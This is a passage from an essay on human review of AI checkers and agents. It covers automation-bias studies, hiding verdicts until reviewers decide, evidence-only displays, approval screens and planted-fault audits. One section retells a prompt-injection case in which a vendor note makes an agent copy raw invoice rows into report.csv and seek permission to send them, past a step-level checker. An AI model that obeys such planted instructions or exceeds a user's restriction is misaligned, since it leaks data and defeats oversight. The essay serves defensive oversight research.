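All four figures are below 21.9%, but they also depend on how she reacts once she sees the verdict. She may have found a real fault and let a "safe" verdict talk her out of it, or she may have approved a faulty change and refuse to believe a correct flag. Under the original assumption of independent errors, the pair misses

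0.068 + 0.332 × s + 0.102 × w

where s is the share of correct flags that she dismisses after approving a faulty change, and w is the share of correct objections that she drops after a "safe" verdict. The 10.1% assumes that s is 10% and w is zero.

Stubbornness does more damage here than deference. If the reviewer dismissed about 45% of the correct flags, she and the label would together miss 21.9%, and hiding the label at first would have gained nothing. If she handled flags well but dropped every correct objection of her own, they would miss 20.3%. The value of deciding first therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers are willing to change their minds.

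### Mammography software as a second reader

Early mammography software came with a similar rule. Radiologists were supposed to use it as a second reader, examining the images on their own before going back to any areas the program had marked. They could add findings based on the marks, but they were not supposed to drop a finding because the program hadn't marked it.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how closely radiologists in clinics followed this rule. In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi's team, readers were told to look at the films before the marks, but still caught fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers working without the program.

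That doesn't prove that they disobeyed the instruction to examine the films first. A reader could have followed it and then dismissed something odd because it had no mark, which would have broken the other half of the rule. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on an instruction. If the software hides the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a first decision, she can't look early, and anyone can see whether she later dropped an objection.

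### People who decided first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of getting people to think before they accept an AI's advice. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. In one design, they answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. The AI was simulated and picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

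The analysis covers 199 people recruited online, and these are the results for picking the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | The three slower designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The slower designs clearly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, so people using the slower designs must have done about five percentage points worse when the AI was right.

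Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three slower designs, so their experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute. It does suggest that deciding first gives limited protection against wrong suggestions. People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion should start out about as accurate as people without AI. If those who decided first ended up near the 27% average, they abandoned almost half of their correct answers when the AI suggested something else.

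Experienced professionals behaved very differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs and decide which of 33 findings each dog's X-rays showed. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's results and could change their answers.

The radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with them on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who decided first. The gap was widest for findings the AI had flagged, which the first group reported 71% of the time and the second group 65%. When the AI had not flagged a finding, the first group reported it 7% of the time and the second group 8%, which is not a significant difference. So this study gives little sign that the absence of a flag reassured the radiologists, though with so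 few participants it could have missed a modest effect.

For findings that need immediate care, the order made almost no difference even when the AI raised a flag (67% and 65%). The radiologists may have been more careful with these. If code reviewers also recognise dangerous changes and take more care with them, hiding the verdict might matter less for a login change than for a routine one.

Accuracy was also nearly the same, at 91% with the AI's results visible and 90% for those who decided first. On the findings where the correct diagnosis was least in dispute, those who decided first were correct more often when the AI was wrong (66% instead of 62%) but less often when it was right (94% instead of 96%).

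Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied lay people who used risk scores to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, or to judge how risky a loan was. According to Fogliato and colleagues, making people record a prediction before they saw the score improved their performance only marginally. Fogliato's earlier experiment with a similar set-up found no difference.

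Green and Chen also found that, whatever the design, participants couldn't judge how accurate they or the scores were, and didn't adjust their reliance on the scores to how well the scores performed. Any reviewer who takes a second look after disagreeing with the checker has to make this kind of judgement to decide which of them is more likely to be right.

### A randomised test from 2026

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides the clearest recent result in favour of deciding first. The study randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. For each classroom scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation before answering, and the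 third worked without AI. Half of the 12 recommendations contained a plausible error. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched an expert panel's choices.

| Correct final answers | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who judged first also copied the misleading recommendation in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw it first. With misleading advice, their accuracy was about the same as that of the group without AI.

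The result for good advice is uncertain. The one-point difference isn't significant, but after statistical adjustment, the 95% interval runs from roughly 12 percentage points worse for those who judged first to 3 points better. Half of the recommendations in the experiment were misleading, but a useful checker is wrong much less often, so the effect on good advice matters more in practice. If the advice were wrong 17% of the time and the trainees were as accurate as in the table, those who judged first would get 63.2% right overall and the others 61.3%. If it were wrong less than about 6% of the time, judging first would bring no gain, because even a slight reluctance to accept good advice would cancel out the benefit of resisting bad advice.

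A team has to consider how much harm a mistake does as well as the averages, because missing a security flaw can be far worse than the typical mistake in this calculation. But the missed flaw may also be one that the checker flagged and the reviewer refused to recognize.

### When people change their minds

The veterinary radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. The published percentages imply that they added about one in ten of the flagged findings they had initially left out, and dropped about one in fifty of the unflagged findings they had initially reported. Their reluctance to add findings may have been reasonable, since about half of the AI's flags were wrong according to the reference diagnoses. But a reviewer who treated a better checker's flags the same way would get almost no benefit from it. With s at 90% and w at 2%, the pair in the illustration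 would miss about 37% of faults, barely fewer than the reviewer alone.

Yan's trainees changed their minds more often. If about half of their first answers were right, as results from the group without AI suggest, they corrected roughly 40% of their wrong answers after good advice and abandoned roughly 20% of their right answers after misleading advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied how such decisions depend on trust. Doctors recruited online first diagnosed each simulated patient without the AI, then saw the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence before giving a final answer. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

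When the doctors' first answer differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. So trust still has an effect when people decide first, but the effect moves to the moment when they choose between their own answer and the AI's.

The 40% is close to the 45% at which the benefit disappears in the illustration, and the 68% is well past it. That comparison is a little unfair to the decide-first design, because the 21.9% for a visible label assumes that the reviewer misses only 10% of flagged faults. Real people may resist flags just as much when they see them from the start. In Yan's experiment, a third of the answers were wrong even when people saw good advice before answering. Only experiments that include both orders can settle which is better.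 In Fogliato's and Yan's, deciding first led to small losses with good advice and larger gains with bad advice.

Part of the problem may be that people like having their views confirmed. In Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and were more likely to accept them, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. A "safe" verdict will then feel like confirmation to a reviewer who has missed a fault, and a correct flag will look like a false alarm.

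### Pauses, written reasons and the psychiatric study

Srinivasan and Thomason also inserted forced pauses when users reported high trust, and found that this reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. A pause may give people time to notice that the AI is wrong, but it doesn't give someone who distrusts the AI a reason to accept a correct flag.

This would be hard to copy in code review. The participants reported their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't accurately predict moments of high or low trust from behaviour alone. A company would therefore have to keep asking its reviewers how much they trusted the checker. The doctors also found out immediately whether the AI had been right, which gave them a good basis for their trust, but code reviewers usually don't get such immediate feedback.

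Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may not add much. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) tested warnings about chatbots that steer people towards particular choices, such as a more expensive hotel. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations. A well-timed warning reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. Each group had only 30 people, so writing a response might still help or hurt a little. The task was also very different from code review, but the result is a reason not to assume that a mandatory "reasons" box will make reviewers think harder. The reasons may be more useful to the next person who looks at the change.

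Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a clear failure. In a study of 373 people by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), three measures meant to make people think for themselves did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition, meaning that they don't much enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues found something similar for choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong. People with a high need for cognition improved from 2% to 11% with the slower designs, while the rise from 3% to 6% for the others was not significant. (For picking the ingredient alone, both groups improved by about the same amount.)

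Results in the wider literature are just as mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. It classed the effects of interventions as positive in seven cases, negative in five and absent in six. Twenty of the studies used novices.

Twenty studies also had people decide before they saw the advice, usually so that researchers could see who changed their mind. If deciding first protects people from deferring too readily, these studies will tend to understate how much people would defer to a label that is visible from the start. The studies also can't show the effect of deciding first unless they include a group that sees the advice straight away.

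### Which disagreements need a second look

The two kinds of disagreement in step 4 are very different in practice. Take the earlier example of 10,000 changes, of which 1% are faulty. The checker misses 17% of the faulty changes and flags 0.4% of the sound ones. The reviewer, working alone, holds back 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 1,065 changes:

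| | Changes | Of these, faulty |
|---|---|---|
| She approves, the checker flags | 69 | 33 |
| She objects, the checker marks it safe | 996 | 10 |

Nearly half of the 69 changes that she approved and the checker flagged are faulty, so they are worth a second look. They are also few enough that a different person could look at each one. That would help with stubbornness, since the second person has no earlier approval to defend. A team shouldn't rely on the reviewer to ask for help. In the veterinary study, radiologists who decided first wanted a colleague's opinion on 6% of the findings that they had reported and the AI hadn't flagged, compared with 11% among those who saw the AI's results from the start.

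The 996 changes that she held back and the checker marked safe need a different approach. About 1% of them are faulty, the same as for unchecked changes, because her objection happens to raise the odds of a fault about as much as the "safe" verdict lowers them. Asking her to reconsider them all would free many sound changes, but she might also drop some of the ten correct objections. The mammography rule suggests a simpler approach, in which a "safe" verdict never cancels an objection. The change's author can answer the reviewer's concern, as in any review, and the reviewer can withdraw it if the answer is good. The team loses some time this way, but no more than it already loses to unnecessary objections.

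The numbers would differ with less cautious reviewers or a checker that raises more false alarms. A team can get its own numbers from the log, except those in the last column, which require finding out which changes were actually faulty.

### Token decisions, time and dislike

A reviewer can reveal the verdict by clicking "approve" without reading the change. If she does this every time and then reads only the flagged changes, the pair misses 25.3% of faults, the same as if she left all the "safe" changes unread. The review would look better than that on record, because each change would have an independent human decision listed.

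The interface can make token decisions easier. In the veterinary study, every answer started at "no" and every likelihood at 0%. About three quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%, and Fogliato and colleagues couldn't tell whether the radiologists had judged these findings absent or just left the default. Most findings were absent, so the defaults may have been harmless, but a review form should still have no default decision. The log can also reveal some token decisions, such as when a reviewer approves a large change within seconds.

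Hiding the verdict doesn't make an inattentive reviewer read the change, though. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts never saw the classifier's verdict and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

The veterinary radiologists who decided first took about as long as those who saw the AI's results immediately, averaging 191 seconds per image compared with 189. But times varied so much between individuals that the study could have missed a real difference. In code review, the bigger drawback is that reviewers lose the time a visible label would have saved them. If each of the forty changes in the invented reviewer's queue takes ten minutes to read, she needs almost seven hours to read them all, and many teams adopted triage because they don't have that much time.

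People may also dislike this arrangement. The radiologists who decided first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this could be due to chance. They also rated it much lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2). They had already done the work by the time they saw the AI's results. In Buçinca's experiment, people found the slower designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more or liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A team that picks the review tool its reviewers prefer may therefore get less protection.

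### Hiding only some verdicts

Because of these drawbacks, a team might hide verdicts only where missed faults would do the most harm, such as in code for logins or payments. It could also hide only the "safe" verdicts and show flags immediately. If the reviewer then read unflagged changes as carefully as she does without a checker, the pair in the illustration would miss 15.1% of faults. She would also see each correct flag before she had decided to approve the change, so stubbornness would be less of a problem.

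However, she would soon learn that the checker has marked any change without a flag as safe. Radiologists faced the same situation with unmarked mammograms. The system could make a missing flag less informative by showing her a random half of the flags at the start and the rest only after she has decided. In the example with 10,000 changes, about 1 in 170 of the changes she first saw without a flag would then be faulty, instead of 1 in 580. She would have more reason to read them carefully, and she would still see the remaining flags before the changes were merged.

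A third option is to hide all verdicts on a random share of changes. This does little to protect the product directly. In the illustration, hiding the verdict on a tenth of changes lowers the overall miss rate only from 21.9% to 20.7%. The main benefit is that the team can compare how reviewers treat similar changes with and without a label. If reviewers spend half as long on "low risk" changes when they can see the label, or raise far fewer objections, the team will know that the label is not just advisory in practice.

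Reviewers will notice when a verdict is missing and may take extra care with those changes, which would make the comparison overstate the label's effect. The comparison will also provide much more evidence about scrutiny than about missed faults. A tenth of 10,000 changes is 1,000, and at the rates in the example, fewer than two of these would be faulty changes that the checker had marked safe.

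## Showing evidence without a verdict

Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided also leaves her without help while she reads. A tool can instead show her the facts it has gathered without its conclusion. For the login change, the screen might omit the "low risk" label and show that the agent rewrote the code that ends sessions, and that no test changes a password while a second session is open. She would still have to work out whether these facts matter.

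Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this approach evaluative AI. The person chooses a possible answer to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending an answer. For a code change, the system would give reasons to think the change is safe and reasons to think it isn't.

### A permitted email with forbidden contents

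A permission prompt usually shows only the agent's next action, which may look harmless without the steps that led to it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only".
2. One vendor's note contains an attacker's instructions. The agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
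3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A checker that looked only at the third step could reasonably label that step safe.

The researchers designed an approval screen for such cases, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A program supporting the screen records what the agent does, ignoring the agent's own account, and tracks which files came from which. If the agent reads several sources before writing a file, the program treats the file as possibly containing material from all of them.

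In the invoice case, the ledger shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It then displays a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can open the two recorded events that support this statement. The screen doesn't label the action as breaking the restriction, so the user has to work that out.

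### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
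| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between their results reflects only how the screen organised those facts. After adjustment, the rate of approving harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Giving people more information accounted for 22.5 points of the total 30.8-point drop, or nearly three quarters.

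A larger study could settle whether the ledger works better than the log. If the true rates are 24.2% and 32.5%, each screen would need about 450 decisions on harmful requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This study had 120 per screen. The estimate of 450 is optimistic because it treats each person's decisions as independent.

The fuller screens seem to have helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones (higher sensitivity, in signal detection theory), but also made them more willing to refuse either kind (a lower criterion). If refusing a harmful request counts as a hit, sensitivity (d′), pooled across participants, was about 1.3 with the plain prompt, 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the ledger. The pooled criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.35 and then 0.19.

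That readiness to refuse causes few problems when half of the requests are harmful. If only 100 requests in 10,000 were harmful, people who behaved the same way with the ledger would refuse 76 of them, along with about 1,400 harmless ones. In practice, so many of their refusals would prove needless that they would probably start approving more requests, and would then miss more of the harmful ones.

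The ledger also takes about twice as long as a plain prompt, and the extra 17 seconds add up to 14 minutes over 50 prompts. By then, Anthropic's testers had mostly stopped catching the dangerous command, so a tool maker would do better to keep such screens for the few actions that could cause serious harm.

Results didn't improve with the ledger in one kind of case, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

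### When the monitor misses something

The volunteers always saw correct statements. In real use, a program has to find the relevant connections itself. Hossain and colleagues tested their program separately, and it raised a correct alert in 107 of 120 harmful cases (89.2%), missed seven and reported missing evidence in the other six.

Those 13 failures could cancel out the ledger's advantage. Suppose that people approve 24.2% of harmful requests when the program works, and all of them when it fails. They would then approve

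0.892 × 24.2% + 0.108 × 100% = 32.4%

which is almost exactly the rate with the plain log. Real users should do somewhat better, because the screen would at least show them the gaps in six of the 13 cases. But an ordinary-looking statement on a harmful request could reassure them much as a false "safe" label would.

The researchers also let the program block actions by itself. In 120 runs where an attacker tried to mislead the agent, this cut runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The scenarios differed from the volunteers', so the results aren't directly comparable, but the program seems to have done better alone than people did with its evidence.

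If so, asking people to confirm the program's clear verdicts is of little use. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the program decide those cases and sending people the ones where it lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing. Such cases could be common in ordinary software. When the researchers removed part of the record and had the program block whatever it couldn't judge, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

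### Evidence for both answers

The ledger study can't show whether leaving the verdict out helped, because none of its screens included one. Benk and Miller made that comparison with their word puzzles. The groups that saw GPT-4's recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme. Another group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation. This group's criterion was only 0.09 below that of people working alone, which was not a significant difference.

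The 95% interval for that figure runs from about −0.21 to +0.03, so the shift could still have been as large as the 0.19 for people who saw only a recommendation. The groups that got more than a recommendation provide better evidence. The shift was largest, at 0.34, when people also got an explanation, and it was still 0.21 when they could explore other interpretations. Extra evidence apparently doesn't undo the effect of a verdict already on the screen.

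As the experiment went on, people who saw recommendations, with or without an explanation, also lowered their standard further. People who saw only the evidence did not, and their sensitivity improved the most between the training and the test. But they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate overall. For code review, that is a lot of extra time to spend for a steadier standard, unless the errors it prevents are serious.

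Two other experiments had conflicting results on accuracy. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. People who saw evidence about all three answers made better decisions than people who saw a recommendation with the evidence for it. The first group followed wrong predictions less often but rejected correct ones slightly more often.

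Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such gain. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the person earned more, 0 if not), so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

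| Help provided | Brier score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 s |

The differences in score were not significant. The model was only slightly better than people working alone, so they had little to learn from it, and each participant made only four decisions. But the last row shows that when evidence is one click away, people may not open all of it. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened both sides of the evidence every time, even though they could earn up to £6 for accurate answers.

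### Faster checking and false confidence

Evidence can also reassure people without helping them find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. The researchers started with the agent's ordinary record of steps and screenshots, then tried to improve on it.

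The ordinary record was too long to be much use. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

The second study tested three summary designs. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that easy to believe, but a reasonable process can still include an error, such as a wrong price.

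In the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with this display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record. Judging by the published averages, this gain did not come from catching more errors. Participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

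They did feel surer when they accepted a wrong answer with the new display. Their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. There were few cases, so the intervals are wide, and the one for speed is consistent with no difference. Still, a reviewer who misses the same errors but feels surer about accepting them is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

This display still gave verdicts, though. It put a green check mark beside each requirement recorded as met in the agent's record, even if the requirement had not been met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. The ledger had no check marks, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the check marks, but a tool meant to leave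 the judgement to its users should probably omit them.

### Evidence has to make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that evidence helps in some experiments and not in others because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer unchecked.

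They tested this on 731 people using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route didn't clearly change how often people accepted wrong exits. In large mazes, which are hard to solve unaided, people shown the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because following them across a maze takes about as much effort as solving it. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

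The blue line works because breaking through a wall is always a mistake and a program can detect it. A tool can also detect that no test runs a changed line, or that a change adds a new way to reach customer data. Establishing that the old sessions should have ended is much harder, because that depends on what the team wants the login code to do. A paragraph explaining why the change seems fine would be more like the written directions, because the reviewer would still have to read the code to check it.

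People often fail to collect the decisive evidence themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work. They tested the work and looked at its output, but did not run the check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In the login case, a reviewer could see every existing test pass and still not know what happens to old sessions after a password change.

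### Rewards, effort and attitudes

Putting evidence beside a claim doesn't guarantee that people use it well. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and people had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

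How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, which they could check against the table. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the reporting rules, although those rules were also on the screen. Showing the evidence helps most with errors that people can see once they look in the right place, and the session fault probably isn't one of them.

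Beck and colleagues also varied the effort and the reward. To vary the effort, they made half of the participants type the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly raised their criterion for rejecting a figure.

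Code review has the same imbalance, since approving takes a click while objecting means explaining what is wrong. A team that wants fewer missed faults could let reviewers mark a line as suspicious without writing anything at first. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the figures and others correct them. In code review, the person who raises a concern then wouldn't have to investigate it. The team would also get more false alarms.

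A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. But in Vasconcelos's mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. A guaranteed payment for every correct answer may motivate people more than a small chance of a prize, or the emissions tables may have been too hard for extra effort to help.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. Their suspicion helped because more than half of the figures were wrong. With a checker whose "safe" labels are wrong once in several hundred changes, the same suspicion would mostly produce needless objections. Only 1,230 participants completed the survey on attitudes. The experiment also had no group without AI suggestions,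 so it can't show how much the suggestions helped or hurt.

### Whether choosing the evidence is already a verdict

A sceptic could object that a tool can't leave the judgement open, because someone or something has to choose what the reviewer sees. In the invoice case, the same screen shows the words "summary totals only" and a statement that the file came from raw rows, which leaves the reviewer little to judge. The program that picks those facts also computes the verdict. Hossain and colleagues themselves call the summary "a new point of trust".

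The experiment by Le and colleagues makes the objection mathematically exact. They measure how strongly each finding supports an answer by its weight of evidence. For a code change, that would be

weight = log [ P(finding if the change is safe) / P(finding if it is faulty) ]

A positive weight supports "safe" and a negative one counts against it. If the findings are independent and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the model's prediction is simply whichever answer the sum favours. Take some invented weights for the login change:

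| Finding | Checker's weight | Reviewer's weight |
|---|---|---|
| The change is small | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| The agent's earlier changes worked | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| All tests pass | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| The change alters session code | −1.1 | −3.3 |
| Total | +1.5 | −0.7 |

A reviewer can reconstruct the hidden label by adding up the checker's column. The total is +1.5, which makes "safe" about 4.5 times as likely as "faulty".

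But the reviewer doesn't have to accept the checker's weights. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ignores dense hair in a picture of a patient's skin, however much weight the model gives it. If the reviewer knows that session code has caused trouble before, she might triple the weight of that finding, as in the last column, and the total then points to a fault. She couldn't make that correction with only a "low risk" label, because she couldn't see what went into it.

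Which evidence the tool shows also matters. One of Le's groups saw only the evidence about the model's hidden prediction, and made worse decisions than the group that saw evidence about every possible answer. A display that lists only reasons a change is probably safe would be very close to a safety label. If the display must also list the best reasons to doubt that the change is safe, the reviewer has specific things to check first.

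The objection is much stronger for facts that the tool leaves out. The reviewer can reweigh the four findings, but none is about old sessions surviving a password change. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants complained that an agent's citations "force us to go on the same path", since people can check the sources the agent used but not the ones it never opened. Kornowicz found signs of the same narrowing. When people without AI described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics of the person they were judging. The groups with AI averaged between 1.6 and 2.0, whether or not they saw a recommendation. Evidence without a verdict may therefore protect reviewers better against commission errors than against omission errors, which are the main danger of a false "safe" label.

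A team can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which facts the reviewer sees, so that the selection doesn't depend on the checker's opinion of the change. Every change to login code could come with the same items, such as which session functions it alters, which changed lines the tests don't run, and what the checker couldn't examine. The team first has to set up a system to record these facts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes this point about large codebases, where the evidence a reviewer needs is absent unless the surrounding system records it.

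Even a fixed list can omit a fact that reviewers need, and they may take a list with nothing alarming on it as a sign that the change is safe. Hossain and colleagues recommend a study that deliberately gives people wrong or incomplete summaries and measures whether they notice. A software team could do the same with the login change by leaving the session code off the list and counting how many reviewers still read that code.

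## Planted faults, random audits and reviewer rotation

To count how many reviewers miss a problem, a team has to know where the problem is. Airports add X-ray images of weapons to the scans of real passengers' bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many weapons they miss, a method called threat image projection. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to at least 1964, when Broadbent discussed it for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

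### Weapons in passengers' bags

The software adds an image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to 1% to 4% of bag scans. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was a planted image. If it was, the image disappears and the screener checks the scan again. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag itself. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the planted images must take extra training.

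Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether airport screeners' scores on planted images reflect how well they find real prohibited items. They compared four years of scores from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images, with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the real items, and a screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding one. Screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the scores overstate how well they detect real items.

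It is less clear whether the planted images also improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't easily check the result because performance data on the system are classified.

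### Why rare targets get missed

Laboratory research gives a reason to expect planted faults to help. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching simulated baggage scans missed 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

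Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a setting where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the later reading. One of the researchers suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in screening.

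Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Automated triage makes faults rare among the changes labelled "safe", which are the ones people are tempted to skim. In the earlier example, 1 in 100 changes was faulty before triage and 1 in 580 of those labelled "safe". If the checker missed 5% of faults instead of 17%, the second figure would be about 1 in 2,000. A better checker leaves fewer faults to find, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them, even if they ignore the label. Nobody seems to have measured this in code review, where a decision can take ten minutes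 instead of a few seconds.

### Bursts of frequent targets

The effect is hard to counter. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering, recording them on video, and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. A minimum reading time for code changes might fail in the same way.

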